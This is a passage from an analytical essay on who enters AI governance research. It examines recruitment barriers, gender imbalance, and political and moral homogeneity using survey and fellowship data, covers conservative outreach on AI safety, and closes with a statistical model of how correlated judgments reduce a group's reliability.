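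These results describe the network better than they explain who got in. The advisers could suggest only people they had heard of, so someone who worked on AI risk in a ministry and never went to the movement's conferences would probably not have been invited. Rose also points out that the survey mostly covered people who had succeeded, and tells us little about those who started on this path and gave up. The respondents included biosecurity specialists and people who worked on building the movement, so the percentages aren't figures for AI governance alone.

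### Narrowing the pool by accident

A programme can advertise openly and judge every application fairly but still end up with similar participants, partly because preparation takes time. Participants in the Cambridge course spent an average of 4.8 unpaid hours a week on it, or about 34 hours over the seven weeks of discussions, and one spent 85 hours. Finding that time is easier for a student in the summer holidays than for someone with a full-time job and children.

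Even with a stipend or salary, a short contract is harder for some people to accept than for others. A graduate who takes a three-month fellowship may give up very little, while a 40-year-old civil servant may have to resign from a permanent job. FHI paid its scholars according to experience, which made the post more attractive to older applicants, but the job still ended after two years. Short contracts could therefore keep the field young even if the selectors had no preference for youth.

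Location also affected who could take part. According to its *Research Scholars Programme* page, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) required scholars to live in Britain and, in normal times, expected them in its Oxford office about three days a week. FHI expected to be able to arrange visas, but scholars still had to be able to move. Online courses didn't require a move, and most of the Cambridge course's participants and facilitators lived outside Britain. But its scheduling system worked badly for people outside the British time zone, some people could not attend the talks, and a few found it hard to contribute because of a language barrier.

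Asking for academic references can also favour recent students. FHI advised applicants to give at least one academic referee, which is harder for someone who left university 15 years ago than for a recent graduate. Its examples of relevant degrees were in technical subjects, in which it included economics and analytic philosophy. FHI called this a soft requirement and said social scientists and historians might also be a good fit, but a lawyer reading the list could easily have decided not to apply.

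FHI also deliberately selected scholars who habitually reasoned with numbers and paid attention to long-term effects. The project manager said that common mistakes among otherwise qualified applicants included describing the value of their ideas too narrowly, without discussing the long term, and seeming overconfident. These criteria were reasonable for a programme about the long-term future, but they gave applicants who had spent years reading the movement's forums an advantage over equally able outsiders, because those applicants knew what a good answer looked like.

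Small disadvantages compound over several stages. If, for example, people with full-time jobs were 80 per cent as likely as students to get through each of four stages, they would be only 41 per cent as likely to get through all four, although no single programme would have treated them very differently.

### A field without a degree course

The people who ran these programmes thought they were opening up the field, and they had a good case. According to EA Cambridge, newcomers to AI safety had previously spent months or years reading blog posts at random. The group compared this to a physicist urging people to contribute to quantum physics when no university teaches it. Cambridge's old discussion group had not helped much, because regulars had large gaps in their knowledge and new members without the background tended not to come back.

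*AI Governance Course*, the call for applications to the 2022 governance course, argued that governance, too, lacked an introduction that could take many people while offering breadth, depth and career information. The course's readings were online, so people could use them without being accepted, which was an improvement on the private documents of 2017.

A common reading list can also make people more alike. The Cambridge participants who gave their details had a median age of 24, and 70 per cent were White, a slightly smaller share than in the wider movement. Some participants found the readings too philosophical or abstract. One thought Dafoe's research agenda repeated intuitions and open questions more than it conveyed knowledge, and another concluded that the AI safety community was too insular and needed to talk to other disciplines.

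It is hard to say how much the courses changed who entered the field. The best estimate is for the 2022 technical course and comes from BlueDot Impact, which now runs the courses. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* counted 123 graduates who later worked more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. But it estimated that only 20 of the 123 would not have been doing so without the course. If the governance course had a similar effect, most of its graduates who entered the field would have done so anyway.

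## The gender imbalance, 2014 to 2026

The student groups, courses and fellowships that fed AI governance drew heavily on effective altruism, and most effective altruists are men. In the EA Survey, which relies on volunteers, women were 22.5 per cent of respondents in 2014. Their share rose to 29.8 per cent in 2018, then was 26.5 per cent in 2020, 29.3 per cent in 2022 and 26.3 per cent in 2024. The latest drop may reflect a change in who responded rather than women leaving the movement, since about 40 per cent fewer people answered the question about gender in 2024 than in 2022.

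Technical AI safety was far more male. In early 2024, the software company AE Studio surveyed about 125 technical AI safety researchers, also known as alignment researchers, and found almost nine men for every woman (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Its parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists found about two men for every woman.

If governance researchers resembled the wider movement, between a quarter and a third of them would be women, compared with about one in ten if they resembled alignment researchers.

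### Women in governance research

The best evidence about interest in governance comes from MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety that also covers policy. In two application rounds for 2024 and early 2025, 719 applicants gave their gender and said which research directions interested them. MATS compared the percentages of women and men interested in each direction. Women's interest relative to men's was highest in AI governance and lowest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers.

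Men could still outnumber women among those interested in governance, because far more men than women applied. In a hypothetical pool of 600 men and 200 women, if 30 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women chose governance, that group would have 180 men and 90 women. Women would be a third of those interested in governance but only a quarter of all applicants. In the 2024 EA Survey, women were also slightly more likely than men to be pursuing careers in government and policy, though the difference could be due to chance.

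At least three of the nine people in the 2017 launch photograph of Dafoe's group were women: Jade Leung, Baobao Zhang and Roxanne Heston. GovAI credits Leung with helping to found and lead it, and by 2026 she was chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. Zhang co-wrote most of GovAI's early work on public opinion.

GovAI's reports do not give the gender of its staff, so a count has to rely mostly on first names, which can mislead. The table draws on the researchers and affiliates GovAI named as joining in 2019 and 2020, the staff list in GovAI's (2024) annual report, and the team page from November 2026.

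| Group at GovAI | People | Women, judging by first names |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and affiliates who joined in 2019 and 2020 | 12 | 3 |
| Researchers, May 2024 | 17 | 3 |
| Other staff, May 2024 | 8 | 4 |
| Researchers, November 2026 | 28 | About 8 |
| Other staff, November 2026 | 32 | About 22 |

Women were a quarter of the early joiners, 18 per cent of the researchers in 2024 and about 29 per cent in 2026. The apparent rise since 2024 could easily be chance, since one more woman in 2024 would have raised that year's share by six percentage points. The figures are enough to show that GovAI's research staff was mostly male, though less so than the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey. Jehn and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of authors on global catastrophic risks are men, which is close to the figures for GovAI.

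By 2026 about half of the 60 people on GovAI's team page were women, but most of them worked in operations, hiring, research management and other support roles. The executive director, the director of research, the principal researcher and the lead on international governance were all men. Effective altruists showed a similar split in 2024, when 20 per cent of men and 14 per cent of women said research was their main career strategy. Women were more likely than men to choose building organisations, building the community or communication.

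When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, four of the five people it named as president, acting director and heads of department were men. But three of the five members of its new advisory board were women: Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

### Applying and being selected

A field can end up mostly male because few women apply, because employers reject women at a higher rate than men, or because women leave. Even a modest difference in selection would compound over several stages. If 1,000 applicants, 30 per cent of them women, went through three stages that each kept 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, about 88 men and 19 women would remain. The share of women would have fallen from 30 to 18 per cent.

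MATS has published figures that can be used to check for such an effect. Its *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports how many men and women applied to its four most recent cohorts, up to summer 2026, and how many met its mentors' standard.

| Cohort | Women among applicants who gave a gender | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
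| 9 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. In cohort 10 the 95 per cent confidence intervals were 4.9 to 9.8 per cent for women and 6.7 to 10.2 per cent for men, so the data do not show a real difference. Across the four cohorts, 77 of 989 women (7.8 per cent) and 194 of 2,376 men (8.2 per cent) passed. Women were 29 per cent of the applicants and 28 per cent of those who passed.

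In the invented example, women were half as likely as men to get through all three stages. The MATS data make a gap that large very unlikely. Allowing for chance, the women's pass rate at MATS was probably between about three-quarters and one and a quarter times the men's, so women may have had a small disadvantage or a small advantage. Most of the imbalance at MATS already existed when people applied.

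MATS also saw no dramatic change in how men and women fared after it changed its selection process for cohort 10. Until cohort 9, each group of mentors reviewed its own applicants. The new review was centralised and partly blinded. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest, and mentors then ranked the finalists.

Equal pass rates do not prove that selection is fair. If women tend to apply only when they are very well qualified, they should pass more often than men, and an equal rate could conceal some bias against them. If weaker female candidates apply because a programme has encouraged them to, an equal rate could conceal bias in their favour. Testing for bias would require comparing men and women with similar qualifications, which the published table does not do.

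The figures also omit a large share of applicants. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications for cohort 10, but the gender table covers only 1,373 of them, or 62 per cent, and only 54 per cent for cohort 9. If men were more likely than women to leave the question blank, the true share of women among applicants would be lower than the table shows.

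The data also cover all five of the programme's tracks, only two of which (policy and strategy, and technical governance) are about governance. Women were probably a larger share of applicants to those two tracks, given their stronger interest in governance, but their pass rate could have been higher or lower than in the technical tracks. Figures from 2025 and 2026 cannot show how FHI or GovAI chose people in 2018, when selection was less formal.

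The share of women among MATS applicants has risen, but perhaps not steadily. MATS had earlier reported 4.6 men for every woman among applicants for winter 2023–24 and 2.6 for summer 2024, so the share of women rose from about 18% to 28%. It then fell to 24% in cohort 7 before rising again. In winter 2023–24, there were four men for every woman among the scholars but twelve among their more senior mentors. Mentors mostly entered the field earlier, so their ratio could reflect whom the field attracted years ago, women leaving before they became senior, or both.

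Government recruitment shows that policy work need not attract mostly men. In the UK government's *Fast Stream Annual Report 2024*, which covers the civil service's graduate scheme, women made up 53.7 per cent of applicants whose gender was known and 50.2 per cent of those recommended for appointment. The AI industry's gender balance is much closer to that of MATS. According to LinkedIn research reported by CIO Dive, women were 26 per cent of people hired into AI jobs in 2025 but half of those hired into other jobs. They held 13 per cent of the most senior AI leadership posts at AI companies in the 27 countries studied. On this measure, the gender balance in AI governance has been closer to that of the AI industry than to that of the civil service.

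### Why fewer women apply

One explanation is that the field recruits from subjects that men dominate. Women received 51 of the 295 American research doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2024, or 17 per cent, according to official figures quoted by WomenTech Network. MATS gave the same explanation for its applicants' interests, saying that men make up around 80 per cent of people in software engineering and physics, and women around 60 per cent of people in the humanities.

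This explanation works well for technical AI safety but less well for governance. Most of the early GovAI researchers whose degrees are known had moved into politics, international relations or law, where women are much better represented than in physics. But they often came through effective altruism, whose members had most commonly studied computer science and mathematics, so the gender imbalance in those subjects could still have affected governance indirectly. A governance institute that recruited from policy schools would probably have had more female applicants.

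The field of politics also mattered, because GovAI's political scientists worked mainly on war and security, and parts of that field are unusually male. *Women in International Security and Cyberspace Fellowship*, from the training organisation GFCE, cites research showing that the UN committee on disarmament and international security has the lowest share of female diplomats of any of the General Assembly's main committees. It also says that women make up less than a quarter of the cyber security workforce. An institute that had hired more specialists in regulation or welfare policy might have drawn on a more balanced group.

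Women may be underrepresented partly because they are less interested in AI. They seem to use it less. Women were 38 per cent of users of Anthropic's Claude in April 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But it also cites a Pew survey in which American women were more likely than men to be concerned rather than excited about AI in daily life. Concern should, if anything, make people more willing to work on controlling the technology. However, the early community put most weight on extreme risks, and someone can worry about deepfakes or their job without wanting to spend a career on extinction risk.

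Men and women in the field may differ over its aims. Berg and colleagues found that male and female alignment researchers had noticeably different views, including on whether alignment work requires an engineering background. But with nine men for every woman, a sample of about 125 contains only about a dozen women, so a few unusual answers could produce such a difference.

Culture is harder to measure. In November 2022 about 60 people, some 40 of them women, met at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam to discuss why the movement had so few women. In groups of five, they spent 15 minutes on causes and 15 on solutions. Bakker and Bos summarised their notes in *Bridging EA's Gender Gap*. Participants thought that mostly male groups tend to bring in more men, that men dominated discussions and that few women gave the main talks at conferences. Some were put off by what they felt was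 a competition to show who reasoned best. Others thought the movement gave too little weight to subjects with many women, such as the social sciences.

These were guesses from a short session, and some of the participants had known the movement for only a few weeks. The organisers acknowledged that their own prompts probably influenced the answers. A commenter on the summary made a firmer claim, that as many women as men came to effective altruism events in London for the first time between 2016 and 2018, but women were much less likely to come back after their first few visits. If that is right, better advertising would not have solved the problem in London.

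Another commenter pointed out that the women and men at those events might have studied different subjects, which could explain much of the difference in who returned. The EA Survey is also inconclusive. People who joined the movement recently include more women than people who joined long ago, which could mean that recruitment has improved or that women leave sooner. Early departures would also reduce the number of women applying to programmes that treat everyone fairly, because a woman who stops going to local events after two visits may never hear about a fellowship.

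The most serious explanation is harassment and unwanted advances. In a late 2023 discussion of a mentoring programme for women, a woman who had worked full-time on AI safety for five years wrote that for a while it seemed to her that every senior researcher she approached for mentorship "tried to date me instead" and then avoided her once she said no. She wrote that most of the advances were respectful, but that there were so many of them that they became a problem. They seriously harmed her career, since a junior researcher who loses a mentor may also lose a project and a reference.

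A lopsided ratio exposes each woman to more unwanted approaches, even if men in the field behave no differently from men elsewhere. If one man in 20 makes unwanted approaches to female colleagues, a group of 50 men and 50 women would contain two or three such men, or about one for every 20 women. A group of 90 men and 10 women would contain four or five, or about one for every two women.

Her account concerns technical AI safety and is one person's experience. She also thought the community was much less openly hostile to women than neighbouring ones she had known, and had noticed more women among recent arrivals. Others in the discussion did not treat her experience as unusual. One called reports of unwanted advances common, and a commenter who argued strongly against favouring women in hiring agreed that sexual harassment was a problem. Nobody seems to have measured how often unwanted advances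 and harassment happen in AI governance, so it is impossible to say how many women they have driven away.

### Athena and the evidence on diverse teams

The Athena programme offered women and people of other marginalised genders two months of mentoring in technical AI safety, starting in January 2024. It began with a week in Oxford and continued online with established researchers. Applicants needed some research or technical industry experience, and Athena promised help in finding jobs and grants afterwards. *Announcing Athena* (2023) listed the obstacles the programme was meant to reduce, including isolation, bias, family obligations and unwanted romantic approaches from male colleagues. It also claimed that research had consistently shown that diverse teams are more innovative, and that having more women among the experts would lead to better advice for governments.

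A commenter checked the four sources behind these claims and found them very weak. One was a study of a software engineering course in which one group of seven women did better than the all-male groups. Another reported that 74 participants in a programme for women in science had liked it. Neither had a control group, and the researcher had taken part in both. The third source was a magazine article about male scientists who had overlooked women's needs, when testing drugs and seat belts, for example, and the fourth was a quotation from Oxfam with no research attached. The commenter doubted that the lesson about seat belts applied to technical alignment, since AI systems are neither male nor female.

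Few people in the discussion defended the studies. Several supported Athena anyway, because AI safety needs as many good researchers as it can get and loses some of them if capable women feel unwelcome. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on women thinking differently from men, only on the field putting off people who could do the work.

The researcher who had described her search for mentors doubted that a researcher's life experience makes any difference to work on how neural networks function. But she thought it could help a great deal with questions about how AI affects groups of people, such as what to do when the people who train a system want different things from it. AI governance consists largely of such questions, so the comparison with seat belts is more persuasive for governance than for the technical research that Athena supported. It still does not show that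 mixed teams give better policy advice.

GovAI visitors had produced more relevant evidence three years earlier. In a paper on women's suffrage and peace, Barnhart, Trager and their colleagues used survey experiments and data on conflicts between countries. They concluded that women are on average less willing to support the use of force, and that this affects policy once women can vote. If so, the gender balance among people making decisions about military AI could affect those decisions. But adding two or three women to a research institute may not have the effect that millions of women voters can have on a government, especially if the institute selects people who already agree with its aims.

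The same discussion turned into an argument about whether employers discriminate against women at all. One commenter cited a large review of academic science that found women had an advantage in hiring in mathematical subjects. Another replied that the review had examined six kinds of possible bias and found equal treatment in three, an advantage for women in one and an advantage for men in two. The review covered universities, so it is indirect evidence about a small non-profit, but its finding on hiring is consistent with the similar pass rates at MATS.

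### Training women already in government

Another approach is to teach AI governance to women who already have some influence over policy. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) does this through its Women in AI Fellowship for diplomats, which brought 33 women from 32 countries and one regional organisation to Geneva for a week in June 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026). They studied the technology and its biases, military uses of AI, and the law of war. They also practised negotiating over military AI in tabletop exercises. Canada, South Korea, ten European governments and Microsoft paid for the fellowship.

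When UNIDIR launched the fellowship, it gave a practical reason for wanting more women involved. Renata Hessmann Dalaqua, who led its work on gender, said that voice recognition, image detection and machine translation recognised men at higher rates than women. She argued that correcting this would take a wider range of people and expertise. This argument is more specific than the general claim about innovative teams, because a system that identifies women less reliably could be especially dangerous in military use.

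UNIDIR's fellowship does not depend on effective altruism for its applicants. UNIDIR chose 33 fellows from 262 applicants in 90 countries in 2025, and received over 200 applications from 100 countries in 2026. The fellowship is a free week-long course in Geneva, which is much easier to fit around a diplomatic career than a three-month fellowship in Oxford, and applying for it doesn't necessarily mean wanting a research job. Even so, with this many applicants, it is hard to believe that few women with policy experience want to work on AI.

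Smaller efforts help women change careers. BlueDot Impact's *Workshop* advertised an evening in London with Successif, a career advice organisation, for women who wanted jobs in technical AI safety or in AI law and policy. Successif planned to draw on three years of advising women and to cover the obstacles specific to them, as well as mistakes anyone changing career might make. There seems to be no published evidence on whether Athena, UNIDIR's fellowship or the London workshop has changed the share of women in the field.

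## Political and moral outlook

The staff of a research institute with equal numbers of men and women can still agree about almost everything. Critics who call the early AI governance community ideologically homogeneous might mean that its members voted the same way, held the same moral theory, or believed the same things about AI. One kind of agreement doesn't imply another. A socialist and a libertarian can both be utilitarians, and two people with identical politics can disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

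Nobody seems to have surveyed governance researchers about any of this, so the evidence again comes from effective altruists and technical AI safety researchers.

### Party politics

The EA Survey has included questions about politics in most years since 2014. In 2024, 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9 per cent in the centre and 4.5 per cent on the right or centre-right, while 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian. The table also includes earlier figures from *EA Survey 2017 Series*, Dullaghan and the 2022 survey.

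| Year | Left or centre-left | Right or centre-right |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 64.8% | 3.3% |
| 2019 | 72% | Just over 3% |
| 2022 | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 70% | 4.5% |

The left's share in 2017 is probably too low, because the analysts may have calculated it from a total that included people who skipped the question. They did so in 2018 and got 62 per cent, but 71 per cent after excluding those people. With that correction, the left's share has stayed between 70 and 77 per cent since 2018. The centre-left has grown steadily, and there are fewer libertarians than in the earliest surveys.

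After the 2024 results came out, one reader suspected that left-wingers had quit the movement over its recent scandals. The analysts checked this by matching the responses of people who had answered in both 2022 and 2024. Of those who had called themselves left in 2022, 27 per cent called themselves centre-left in 2024. Left-wingers were hardly more likely than centrists to drop out of the survey. People on the right dropped out somewhat more often, but only 79 of them had answered in 2022.

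The respondents' youth and education explain little of the imbalance. Among Americans in the 2022 survey, about 37 people were on the left for every one on the right. Americans aged 18 to 29 include about three liberals for every two conservatives, and the ratio is similar among people with postgraduate degrees. Twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism, but this and the age difference together would produce a ratio of only about three to one. Something about the movement's ideas or its existing members probably attracts people on the left or puts off people on the right.

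Dullaghan warned that the meaning of "left" varies by country. One commenter on the 2022 results thought that most respondents were really technocratic liberals who would once have fit in with moderate Republicans. Religious conservatives are scarce, since about 86 per cent of respondents in 2019 were atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

AE Studio's 2024 surveys of effective altruists and alignment researchers, which also compared gender ratios, found even fewer conservatives. Only two of about 250 effective altruists and four of about 125 alignment researchers called themselves conservative. About 80 per cent of the effective altruists and 55 per cent of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited almost all respondents through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a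 related discussion site, and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible one. To be eligible, effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and alignment researchers had to have current grant funding.

Neither AE Studio nor the EA Survey sampled governance researchers specifically, but their figures suggest that an institute could easily have had no conservatives without rejecting one. If GovAI had drawn the nine researchers it had in 2020 at random from a pool in which 4.5 per cent leaned right, there would have been a two in three chance that none of them did. If a quarter of the pool had leaned right, the chance would have been about one in 13.

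### Moral theory

Effective altruists agree at least as much about moral theory as about politics. Most accept consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge results by their effect on everyone's welfare. The main alternatives are deontology, which is based on duties and rights, and virtue ethics, which is based on good character.

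*The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, reported that 69 per cent of 813 effective altruists were consequentialists, 5 per cent virtue ethicists and 2 per cent deontologists. By 2019 the share of consequentialists was 80.7 per cent, according to Dullaghan. People who volunteer for a survey may differ from the rest of the movement, so in 2014 Hurford and colleagues also invited 200 randomly chosen members of its Facebook group. Only 28 replied, but 93 per cent of them were consequentialists, compared with 77 per cent of the volunteers from the same group. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that relying on volunteers exaggerated the share of consequentialists.

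Such agreement could affect governance research. The strongest of the agencies Dafoe described in 2018 would have a monopoly on dangerous AI technology. A consequentialist would mainly ask whether this agency would make catastrophe less likely. Someone who starts from rights might object that nobody had consented to the agency's power, even if it did reduce the risk. Consequentialists can take this objection seriously too, for instance because illegitimate institutions tend to fail, but they are less likely to think of it first. Critics inside the movement later complained more broadly about utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions.

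AE Studio measured moral outlook differently, with a questionnaire about three values:

- tradition: respect for authority, loyalty and social stability
- compassion: care for the vulnerable and fairness
- liberty: personal freedom and resistance to government control

Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored low on tradition and high on compassion, with effective altruists significantly higher on compassion. Both groups were much more divided about liberty, with scores spread around the middle. Alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it.

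The division over liberty matters for at least one policy. More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. When AE Studio used the researchers' personality and values to predict who supported this, the liberty score was the most useful predictor, presumably because a government would have to enforce a pause. So people with similar politics and a shared concern about AI could still disagree about how much power to give the state.

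### Beliefs about AI

Effective altruists did not initially agree that AI was the most important problem. In 2014, 71 per cent of respondents to Hurford and colleagues' survey supported work on poverty and 41 per cent supported work on risks from AI. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that AI had caught up by 2024, when about 70 per cent of respondents gave it top or near-top priority and about as many did so for global health and poverty. On average, respondents wanted to spend 35 per cent of the movement's resources on longtermist causes, 37 per cent on helping people in the near term and 24 per cent on animals. Highly engaged respondents wanted to spend slightly more on longtermist causes, about 39 per cent.

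Respondents to the 2024 survey were also divided about longtermism. When asked whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, they were neutral on average, because one cluster agreed and another disagreed.

Ballan reports that respondents who gave AI a high priority were less willing to defer to mainstream experts. If governance recruits shared this attitude, they may have worried less about the shortage of lawyers and political scientists in the field. But the respondents may simply have thought, as Karnofsky did in 2016, that no established field had the relevant experts.

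AE Studio asked effective altruists what they believed and what they thought their community believed, and found that they misjudged one another's views. They expected their community to rate AI and other existential risks 4.43 out of 5 as promising causes, but the actual average was 3.84, lower than for global health or animal welfare. They also predicted that over 40 per cent would agree that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but only about a quarter did.

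Some of this gap may come from the survey's design. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers separately, so its sample of effective altruists left out many of the people most likely to put AI first. Respondents were guessing about the whole movement, including those researchers. In the EA Survey, which did not exclude alignment researchers, AI ranked level with global health, so the guesses may have been more accurate than they seemed.

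This problem does not affect the alignment researchers' guesses about their own colleagues. In 2024 most of them did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, when most did not. However, they were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured. People who overestimate agreement may keep their doubts to themselves, which would make a community look more uniform than it is to both members and critics.

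Governance researchers probably agreed more than the wider movement did that AI mattered, because they had chosen to work on it. Funding may have strengthened this agreement. AE Studio noticed that the movement's spending matched its survey respondents' own views less closely than the views they attributed to others. It suggested that large funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than ordinary members did. An earlier edition of the *EA Survey* likewise found that members wanted to give larger shares to global health and farm animals than the movement's leaders had wanted to give in 2019. A field that depended on a few funders could therefore be more uniform than the movement it recruited from.

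### Why the lack of conservatives matters for policy

Political uniformity is a greater handicap in governance than in technical research. A researcher's politics don't change the result of an experiment on a neural network, but a bill needs votes to pass, and after the 2024 election Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. A team with no conservatives may not anticipate that many Republicans will see a powerful international agency as a threat to American sovereignty. It will also have fewer members whom Republican staffers already know and trust.

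Opponents can exploit the imbalance too. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, attacked what he called "propaganda money" against the technology, and Fortune (2025) traced that money largely to effective altruists. Such an attack is harder to answer when almost none of a proposal's supporters are Republicans, even though the source of a proposal's funding is not evidence of whether it would work.

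### Reaching the right, 2024 to 2026

AE Studio had been talking to Republican policymakers for months before the 2024 election. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published after Donald Trump's victory, it described meetings with congressional staff, think-tank researchers and representatives of the House task force on AI. It presented alignment as a way to preserve what civilisation has built and stay ahead of China. Its staff found that people needed time to absorb how little anyone understands about the inner workings of AI models. Some then suggested measures of their own, such as more money for the US AI Safety Institute.

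AE Studio concluded that the work needed "more genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)". It had a commercial interest in the conversations, because it urged the government to fund neglected approaches to alignment, its acknowledged speciality. It reported friendly reactions but no change in the law. Rosenblatt's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* (February 2025) attributed much of Washington's new interest to the recent success of the Chinese company DeepSeek and the announcement of Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. Those events may have raised interest more than any change in the sales pitch did.

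In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller spoke about AI risks to a right-wing audience (*My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, 2025). One reader on LessWrong welcomed the attempt but thought much of the talk demonised people who build AI. Language that wins over one audience may alienate another, which is a difficulty for a field whose researchers often work with AI companies.

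Public First Action, a bipartisan non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes its three linked political action committees, one supporting Republicans, one supporting Democrats and one bipartisan. That summer, Public First Action launched a $15 million project for Republicans who had backed AI safeguards. The first advertisements cost over $7 million and featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

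Other conservatives built their own organisations. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, Littlejohn recalls how a group chat grew into plans for an institution, drawn up with Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur and campaigner for children's online safety. They wanted to protect families and workers, and one of their first aims was to keep children away from harmful AI companions. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and other conservative groups formed a coalition for tougher AI rules. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). These groups came to AI mainly through family policy, so they could support some of the same laws as longtermists for different reasons.

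Humans First tried to recruit directly from the right. Spitfire News reported that the group had hired Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, and Alice Rothbauer, a county Republican official, as its Florida director. In May 2026 the group organised a letter from more than 60 of Trump's associates, including his former adviser Steve Bannon. The signatories asked the White House to require a government review of the most powerful models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

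Humans First hired conservatives but still drew suspicion from both the right and the left. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused the group of posing as conservative while organising protests through a left-wing network. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes progressives who worried about joining a data-centre protest because Humans First was co-hosting it.

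Some people in AI safety fear that funding partisan groups will turn the other party against the cause. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argued that this is unlikely while regulating AI companies is popular, because a popular policy makes the politicians who adopt it look better. The examples are anecdotes, such as right-wingers praising Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, for opposing surveillance cameras. But Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a right-wing commentator, were due to appear with a former Anthropic researcher at a "pro-human" AI event in September 2026.

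It is hard to tell how much the outreach achieved. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) found that AI safety and left-leaning "AI populist" committees spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterm elections, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Neither the spending totals nor the poll result measures how many Republicans changed their minds. Gage also lists "MAGA populists" and "AI safety" as separate factions, which suggests that conservatives worried about AI have become occasional allies of the older community more than members of it.

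Conservatives in AI safety have also brought their own policies. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Humans First published an "America First" platform in October 2026 that included both measures. In 2019, GovAI's researchers had warned against careless use of export controls, and the early institutes relied on researchers who could move between countries. A governance institute that hired conservatives could expect similar disagreements among its staff.

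## Criticism from inside the movement, 2020 to 2023

Some effective altruists thought the agreement among the movement's members was a danger. In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, who had known the movement for about five years, wrote an essay for its members about "value-alignment", the degree to which a colleague or candidate shares the movement's goals and ways of reasoning. Like Karnofsky in 2016, she thought people who share goals work together more easily and so get more done for the same money.

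Nobody knows how to improve the distant future, or even what a good one would look like, so a movement that tries to improve it will make mistakes. It needs members who notice and point out those mistakes, and Cremer feared that hiring for agreement would gradually remove such people.

Cremer's explanation doesn't require bad intentions. Leaders fund and hire people who think like them, and some of those people become leaders in turn. Newcomers who like the same blogs and use the same jargon feel at home, while others leave or never join. She also thought members prized intelligence so highly that someone puzzled by a leader's decision might keep quiet for fear of seeming slow. Small disagreements remain welcome, which reassures everyone that criticism works, but fewer people question the basic assumptions. Members who trust one another more than outside experts are also less likely to hear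 those questions from elsewhere.

Cremer relied mainly on her own experience, along with surveys showing unusual agreement on moral theory within the movement, and she asked for better data. She could not find a clear definition of value-alignment in the writings of the organisations that used the term. She wanted them to define it and find out how much alignment was useful, since a group with too little in common can also stop functioning.

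Cremer wrote about the whole movement, but the governance institutes did some of what she described. FHI favoured scholars who already reasoned with numbers and thought about the long term, and 80,000 Hours wanted China specialists who shared the movement's approach.

### What shared errors cost

Statistics can make Cremer's worry more precise. Suppose n researchers estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that an international ban on some kind of AI would last ten years. Each estimate has an error with variance s², which is the average squared error if the errors average zero. The correlation between any two researchers' errors is r, which is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

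The variance of the sum of their errors has n terms of s², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

| Researchers | Correlation (r) | Variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.04s² | 25 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.23s² | 4.3 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.52s² | 1.9 |
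| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505s² | 2.0 |

If researchers' judgments have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 25 judgments is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones, and hiring 75 more researchers hardly helps. The variance of the average never falls below rs², however large the group grows, where r is the correlation and s² is the variance of a single researcher's judgment.

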